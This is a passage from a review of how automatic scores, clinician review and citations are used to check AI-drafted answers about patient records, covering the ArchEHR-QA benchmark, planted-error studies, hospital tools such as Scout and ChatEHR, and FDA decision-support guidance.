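Soni and Demner-Fushman also found that, for answering the question, a ranking based on one student's label per answer was almost the same as the full ranking (tau 0.96). This agreement is somewhat inflated because the full ranking included those same labels. It still suggests that researchers with a limited budget should collect one rating for each of many answers before collecting three for each of a few.

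### Ranking systems and approving one answer

A score can rank systems well but be unreliable for any single answer, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over many cases. Suppose system A is truly three points better than system B, and the error in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 15 points. A will outscore B about 56% of the time on a single case and about 92% of the time when scores are averaged over 100 cases.

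In Zhang and colleagues' tests on machine translation, BERTScore matched human judgement better for whole systems than for single sentences. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.999 for systems and 0.550 for sentences in German to English, and 0.988 and 0.264 in Chinese to English. The system figures use Pearson's coefficient and the sentence figures use Kendall's, so they aren't exactly comparable, but 0.264 means that BERTScore gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in only about 63% of pairs. Soni and Demner-Fushman also report that automatic scores matched human ratings better for systems than for individual answers.

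A clinic that wants to send answers automatically has to know whether each answer is safe. It would need a cutoff score, the share of bad answers that fall below it, and the share of good answers that it would wrongly reject. A rank correlation provides none of these. A more basic obstacle is that a new patient message has no clinician's answer to compare with. Soni and Demner-Fushman therefore propose using automatic scores to compare systems and to detect when an update makes a system worse, with experts still reviewing doubtful or risky answers.

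Even for ranking, the correlations are limited evidence because the 28 systems varied widely in quality, with overall scores from 23.8 to 48.5. It is much easier to rank a good system above a poor one than to order two good ones. A tau of 0.56 across the whole 2025 field is therefore little evidence that the scores can order systems of similar quality, such as those of the top six answer-writing teams of 2026. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues report in *MORQA*, a benchmark of open-ended medical questions, that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore often fail to distinguish between high-quality answers, particularly when a question has several valid answers.

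Differences in style also make it hard to compare systems with similar scores. AL-Smadi's small fine-tuned model outscored Arvan and colleagues' much larger ones, but nobody has rated the 2026 answers by hand, so it's impossible to tell whether its answers were better or only written in a style that the automatic scores favour.

A score that works for one task may also fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues applied BERTScore to image captions, its F1 correlated at only 0.32 with one human measure of quality, although its recall alone correlated at 0.89. The evidence for BERTScore in ArchEHR-QA comes from answers of at most 75 words in a professional register, so researchers should test it again before using it for longer or plainer answers.

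### The same answers under two answer keys

The organisers rescored the 2025 competition using the corrected sentence labels. They also changed the reference text from note sentences and questions to the clinicians' answers. The table shows the results for five of the 24 teams under both scorings.

| Team | Rank, first | Rank, second | Strict F1, first | Strict F1, second | Relevance, first | Relevance, second |
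|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 1 | 19 | 58.6 | 52.8 | 48.8 | 15.4 |
| Neural | 2 | 8 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 43.7 | 28.3 |
| LAMAR | 4 | 1 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| FK | 13 | 2 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 33.8 | 35.9 |
| UIC | 15 | 5 | 46.5 | 51.6 | 31.6 | 33.8 |

DMIS Lab's overall score fell by 19.6 points. The new labels account for 2.9 of those points and the new reference text for the other 16.7. The team's Relevance score went from the highest of the 24 teams to the lowest.

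The changes for all 24 teams also show that the choice of reference text mattered more than the correction of the labels. The two overall rankings have a tau of 0.43, so they order 79 of the 276 pairs of teams differently. The tau is 0.51 for citation F1 alone, but for Relevance alone it is 0.17, which is barely distinguishable from the value for two unrelated rankings.

The clinicians' answers are a better reference than note text for judging whether a system answers the question, because the correlations Soni and Demner-Fushman report between note-text scores and human ratings of this are all weak or negative. Systems placed higher in the first ranking partly because of a habit that the students marked down. Anyone citing a 2025 result should therefore check which of the two tables it comes from.

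Soni and Demner-Fushman showed this effect in the dataset paper with their program that only copies top-ranked note sentences. The table compares that program with three of the nine combinations of model and prompting method they tested.

| Program | Citation F1 | Relevance, note text | Relevance, clinician's answer | Overall, note text | Overall, clinician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 46.2 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 45.6 | 38.2 |
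| Llama 4, answer first | 51.8 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| Mixtral, answer first | 47.7 | 33.4 | 33.8 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.3, answer and citations together | 43.7 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 36.8 | 38.1 |

When the reference was note text, copying beat all nine combinations, almost inevitably, because some of the copied sentences were in the reference word for word. When the reference was the clinicians' answers, copying scored below the best models overall but above five of the nine combinations, and it had the highest SARI (53.6). Its clearest shortfall was on BERTScore, where it scored 30.4 and every model scored at least 36.9. This fits with BERTScore's better match to the human ratings.

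Copying note sentences doesn't fully explain DMIS Lab's fall, because the copying program had a ROUGE of 22.1 against the clinicians' answers, while DMIS Lab had 12.7. DMIS Lab's answers may also have repeated parts of the questions, which were in the first reference text but not in the second.

The effect also appears in scores for individual answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman scored 1,000 answers from their baselines against both references and found a tau of 0.362 between the two sets of scores. In about a third of all pairs of answers, the answer that scored higher against one reference scored lower against the other.

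### How high citation F1 could go

A perfect citation F1 would require a system to reproduce the final labels exactly, and the people who made those labels often disagreed. The 134 cases contain 3,450 note sentences. In the first review, clinicians kept 77.1% of the existing labels. In the second, Demner-Fushman kept 84.7% of the clinicians' labels. (The published counts give 76.9% and 83.3%, so the percentages may be averages over cases.)

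Most of the changes narrowed the definition of "essential". The first review moved 318 sentences from essential to supplementary and 212 from essential to not relevant. The second moved another 323 from essential to supplementary. That makes 853 removals, compared with about 890 essential sentences in the finished dataset. Whether a sentence is essential is clearly a matter of degree, and the final key reflects the last reviewer's threshold.

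These agreement rates can't be read as limits on F1, because they cover all three labels, and more than half of the sentences are not relevant, many of them easy to label. The second review allows an estimate of such a limit. A system that returned exactly the sentences the clinicians considered essential after the first review would have included at least 323 that the final key counts as wrong. If none of the other 253 changes affected the essential sentences, its precision would be about 73%, its recall 100% and its strict F1 about 85. If all 253 affected them in the way that lowers F1 most, its F1 would be about 69.

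A licensed clinician's own labels would have scored between 69 and 85 on this benchmark. This range is probably too high for a clinician working alone, because each reviewer started from someone else's labels and may have left doubtful ones unchanged. The best systems, which scored 58.8 in 2025 and 63.7 in 2026, may therefore be much closer to human performance than they appear when compared with a maximum of 100.

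A system can score above this range, and so higher than another clinician would, by learning from labelled examples which sentences the final reviewer tends to consider essential. But this gain would show a better match to one person's preferences, and its value to patients would be uncertain. The labels could instead give partial credit, for example by weighting each sentence by the share of clinicians who consider it essential.

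The similarity scores have no such estimate. When Demner-Fushman revised the clinicians' written answers, the revisions kept 81.3% of the words, not counting common ones such as "the", but an edited answer is much closer to the original than one written from scratch would be. The organisers could ask a second clinician to answer the same test questions without seeing the first answers, and score the results like any other entry. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell whether the winning score of 36.3 in the 2026 answer-generation task is far below what a clinician would score or already above it.

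## How clinicians and patients check cited answers

Automatic scores can't show whether a single answer is safe to send, so most proposals have a clinician read it first. The clinician's review is then part of the system, and researchers can measure how many errors the clinician misses.

### Planted errors in drafted replies

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits corrected the errors.

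On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and the average was just over 13, so the four errors were about equally hard to catch. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

This was a small simulation, and physicians may be more careful with real patients. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably more than in practice, and people may pay less attention when errors are rare. The experiment also didn't test citations, and the share of errors missed doesn't show how many patients would have been harmed.

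A rough calculation shows what such a miss rate means for a whole system. Suppose a share $e$ of drafts contains an error, an automatic checker catches a share $c$ of those, and the clinician misses a share $m$ of the rest. The share of replies that reach patients with an error is

$$r = e\,(1-c)\,m$$

If 5% of drafts contain an error and clinicians miss two thirds of these errors, 3.3% of replies go out with an error. A checker that catches 80% of the errors first would lower this to 0.7%. This calculation is based on clinicians missing two thirds of the remaining errors too. The real figure would probably be higher, because plausible errors, such as an invented reason for a treatment, are likely to get past both the checker and the clinician.

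### Drafted replies in practice

Hospitals began testing AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages in 2023. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. The live pilots ran mainly in Epic, the leading US record software. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

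Clinicians can edit a draft without checking it for errors, so frequent editing doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Biro and colleagues. A clinician might shorten a reply and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. Researchers often measure how many words clinicians change, but this is weak evidence of whether the clinicians corrected errors.

In a larger 2026 study, researchers led by Dartmouth analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing to do.

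Good writing can also make inaccuracies harder to notice. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues that compared ten replies by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors. Health professionals rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but there was no significant difference in accuracy.

### What checking a citation takes

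Citations should make checking easier because the reader doesn't have to search for the evidence. For example, in Scout, a record search tool built at Duke University's health system, a clinician types a question about one patient and gets an answer with a citation for each claim. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the relevant note text or data point.

The reader still has to decide whether the cited text supports every part of the claim and whether a later note contradicts it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) argues that citations in ChatGPT and NotebookLM give access to the source but don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong, so readers don't know where to start checking.

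Citations help even less with omissions. None of the sentences cited in the bile-duct sample answer mentions the blocked stent, so readers must check the rest of the note to find it.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested whether the tool saves time when users are told to verify its output. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed five cases with Scout and five with the record alone. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which method the participants had used.

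With Scout, the average time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6%. On a scale from 0 to 10, completeness was 0.84 points higher and accuracy was 0.20 points higher, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Participants reported much less mental effort but rated their own performance slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident when they find the information themselves.

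Participants probably didn't check every claim closely. The researchers later split five of Scout's outputs into 187 claims, or about 37 per output. If those outputs were typical and checking a claim took ten seconds, checking every claim in an output one by one would take 6.2 minutes, longer than participants spent on the whole case. The 3.6 minutes saved per case is about six seconds per claim. A tool with long answers can save time only if readers check selectively or can confirm several claims at once. Shorter answers would help, and so would marking the claims that most need checking.

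The trial compared Scout with the record alone, so it can't separate the saving due to citations from the saving due to search and writing. A useful follow-up would give clinicians the same answers with no citations, with links to whole notes, or with highlighted sentences. It would also plant some errors and measure how long clinicians take to check the answers and what share of the errors they catch.

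The closest evidence on precise links to sources comes from outside medicine and is limited. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged source passages for answers that a language model had drawn from documents. They rated passages selected by the researchers' system, BLIP, as containing the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than passages from an ordinary search. When participants had no passages, or insufficient ones, they often went back to keyword searches. They found long passages hard to interpret even when nothing in them was unnecessary. These results support citing short, specific passages, but the published ratings measure usefulness, not time saved.

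### Do citations lead to checking or only to trust?

The best evidence on how often people open citations also comes from general question answering. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions.

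Participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations than to answers without them, even when the citations were random. Ratings were higher for relevant citations than for random ones, so participants did pay some attention to the citations. Ratings were no higher with five citations than with one.

Participants checked citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. These figures may overstate how much participants read, because the researchers tracked checks by mouse, and hovering over a citation was enough to reveal its web address.

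People had less trust in answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. Seeing a poor source could also have lowered people's trust, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Clinicians may behave differently because they are responsible for what they send and can recognize a good source. They also have less time, and comparable figures for them are hard to find. For clinicians too, a citation can raise trust even if nobody reads the source. A system that cites a loosely related sentence for an unsupported claim could therefore do more harm than one that leaves the claim uncited.

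More detailed evidence can make readers more sceptical. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) tested an interface that splits an answer about research papers into claims, matches each claim to evidence, and lists relevant claims from the papers that are missing from the answer. The 26 participants, researchers and engineers at NASA, each edited one AI-written text with this interface and another with an ordinary chat interface.

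| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell, but participants kept about as much of the AI draft as before. The differences in similarity and confidence were not statistically significant. More than half the participants complained about a lack of time, and answers took about 90 seconds to process. One participant reported relying on the AI more because of the time limit, and such time pressure would be common in a clinic.

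As with drafted replies, the amount of editing is a weak measure of checking, because a careful reader should leave a correct text unchanged and may need to change only a word to fix a serious error. The study doesn't show whether participants caught more errors with PaperTrail, but PaperTrail's list of omitted claims would still be worth testing on patient records.

### Hospital tools in live use

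Stanford Medicine opened its record assistant, ChatEHR, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. Users choose a time range and types of data, then ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in roughly the first three months.

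Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 719 summaries for errors by comparing them with passages retrieved from the patients' records, using a method adapted from VeriFact. By this estimate, the average summary had 0.73 claims with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at least two such errors. Staff who reviewed errors from an earlier pilot found mostly mistakes in the order of events, numbers, who had done what and the purpose of a care plan.

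These figures don't cover direct questions, which made up 42% of queries. They also depend on the automated judge, which can be wrong. At Duke, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check Scout's outputs with a similar method, then reviewed all 187 claims in five outputs by hand. The judge had flagged 17 claims as errors, but the record supported 11 of them. If the same share of the Stanford judge's flags were wrong, the true number of errors per ChatEHR summary would be about 0.8 instead of 2.33. This is only an illustration, since the Duke sample was small and the judges were different models.

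Of the six Scout claims that failed, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The main problems were outdated information and symptoms listed in the wrong category. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accurately describes this review as finding no fabricated content. But an outdated claim can be just as harmful as an invented one, and it is harder to catch because the cited note supports it. Showing the date on every evidence card would help, as would a warning when a later note covers the same subject.

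Stanford also tested MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays for discharge. According to epocrates, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked its own drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. Eleven hospital physicians received the drafts by email over ten weeks and could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised by how readily the physicians used the drafts.

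Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports the physicians' feedback on 100 summaries. The table compares this feedback with the results for the other two tools.

| Tool and output | How it shows sources | Who looked for errors | Unsupported | Contradicted or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, 719 summaries | no automatic citations yet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary |
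| Scout, 70 trial outputs | a citation and evidence card for each claim | GPT-4.1 | 0.38 per output | 0.34 per output |
| MedAgentBrief, 100 summaries | a link from each statement to its note | the physicians using it | 2% of summaries | 20% of summaries |

The physicians also found omissions in 25% of the MedAgentBrief summaries. The other two tools' automated checks weren't designed to measure omissions. The physicians judged most of the unedited summaries harmless and none likely to cause severe harm.

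This table is not a sound basis for ranking the tools, because their outputs differ in length and purpose, and an automated judge flags many small discrepancies that a physician would ignore. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and the experiment with planted errors suggests they would have missed some. However, they knew their patients and could recognise mistakes that comparing the output with the record would not reveal.

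Physicians' impressions of time saved were also unreliable. They believed MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed that five of seven saved at most 2.9 minutes, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many still found the work less tiring.

### Monitoring after launch

Duke made Scout available to 8,306 provider accounts in July 2026, and users first had to take a course of about 11 minutes. Between the first trials and early August, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Yeh and colleagues studied adoption and did not measure accuracy again, although the tool had changed since the trial. For example, Duke had replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with a two-year window, partly to reduce cost. In May, 31.7% of tasks had used the whole record. A two-year window could exclude an old diagnosis or drug reaction,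 and a reader who doesn't see it in the answer might assume it never happened.

Hospitals can't rely on users to report such problems. About 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, and Scout's early users rated only 4.2% of its answers. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, found that feedback on their hospital's assistant declined once it was in routine use, and concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

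Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to AI-written text. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. These clicks would be easy to log, but a high number could also mean that the answers are confusing. A hospital could learn more by occasionally placing known errors in a training environment and measuring how many its clinicians catch.

Companies also sell tools for asking questions about records. Shah and colleagues mention summary functions from Epic, chat tools from Evidently and Ambience, and the patient tools ChatGPT for Health and Claude for Health, but give no error rates for any of them. Measurements from live use are much harder to find for these products than for the tools that hospitals built themselves. A hospital that buys one should test it on its own records.

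### When the patient is the reader

A patient who uses such an assistant alone has no clinician to catch its errors, and citations help her less than they would help a clinician. She can confirm that a sentence about a blocked stent is in her record, but may not know whether it explains why doctors chose ERCP over medication. She is also unlikely to notice if the answer omits an important test or a later note.

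But patients may be able to spot errors in the record. In the earlier example of the wrongly listed penicillin allergy, the patient is most likely to notice the mistake. She also knows which tablets she takes and whether she attended an appointment. A good interface would therefore ask patients to confirm such facts, explain the cited medical text in plain words beside the original, and direct questions about treatment to a clinician.

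Patient satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant's answers are correct. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a study of MedEduChat, which uses patients' records to answer questions about prostate cancer. Fifteen patients found it easy to use and became more confident about their health. Only the study's three clinicians judged whether its answers were correct, rating them about 2.9 out of 3. So the patients' confidence was probably justified, but a fluent assistant with worse answers might also have raised it.

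Hospitals have started to offer such tools themselves. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot at UC San Diego Health.

### What US guidance requires

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets and intends to apply the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026 that isn't legally binding.

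Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four legal criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

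For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide more than a link to the patient's record. They should also state the software's purpose and intended users, what information it needs, how the algorithm works and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends showing the most important information first.

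In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the criterion partly because the clinician can't see which information it took from the record or which factors most influenced its suggestions. Citations would help the clinician see what information was taken from the record, but they might not help show which factors mattered most, since a model can cite a sentence that had little effect on its answer.

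Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

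The criterion concerns what software is intended to make possible, so developers don't have to show that clinicians actually open the sources or catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. Physicians missed many planted errors, so such testing would be worth doing even where the law doesn't require it.

It isn't always clear whether a record assistant gives recommendations. The FDA doesn't count software as decision support if it only displays or prints medical information. But users can ask about the past ("Why did she have a second ERCP?") or ask for advice ("Should she have another?") in the same text box. Duke says Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, but Gao and colleagues classified 567 of its first 6,641 questions as involving clinical reasoning or decision support.

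The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. Under the guidance, such software meets the definition of a device, however well it shows its sources. The FDA applies its existing policies to it, and for some lower-risk functions doesn't currently enforce the device requirements. Covington points out that the rest of the new guidance is mostly about tools for professionals, so developers of consumer assistants have little specific advice.
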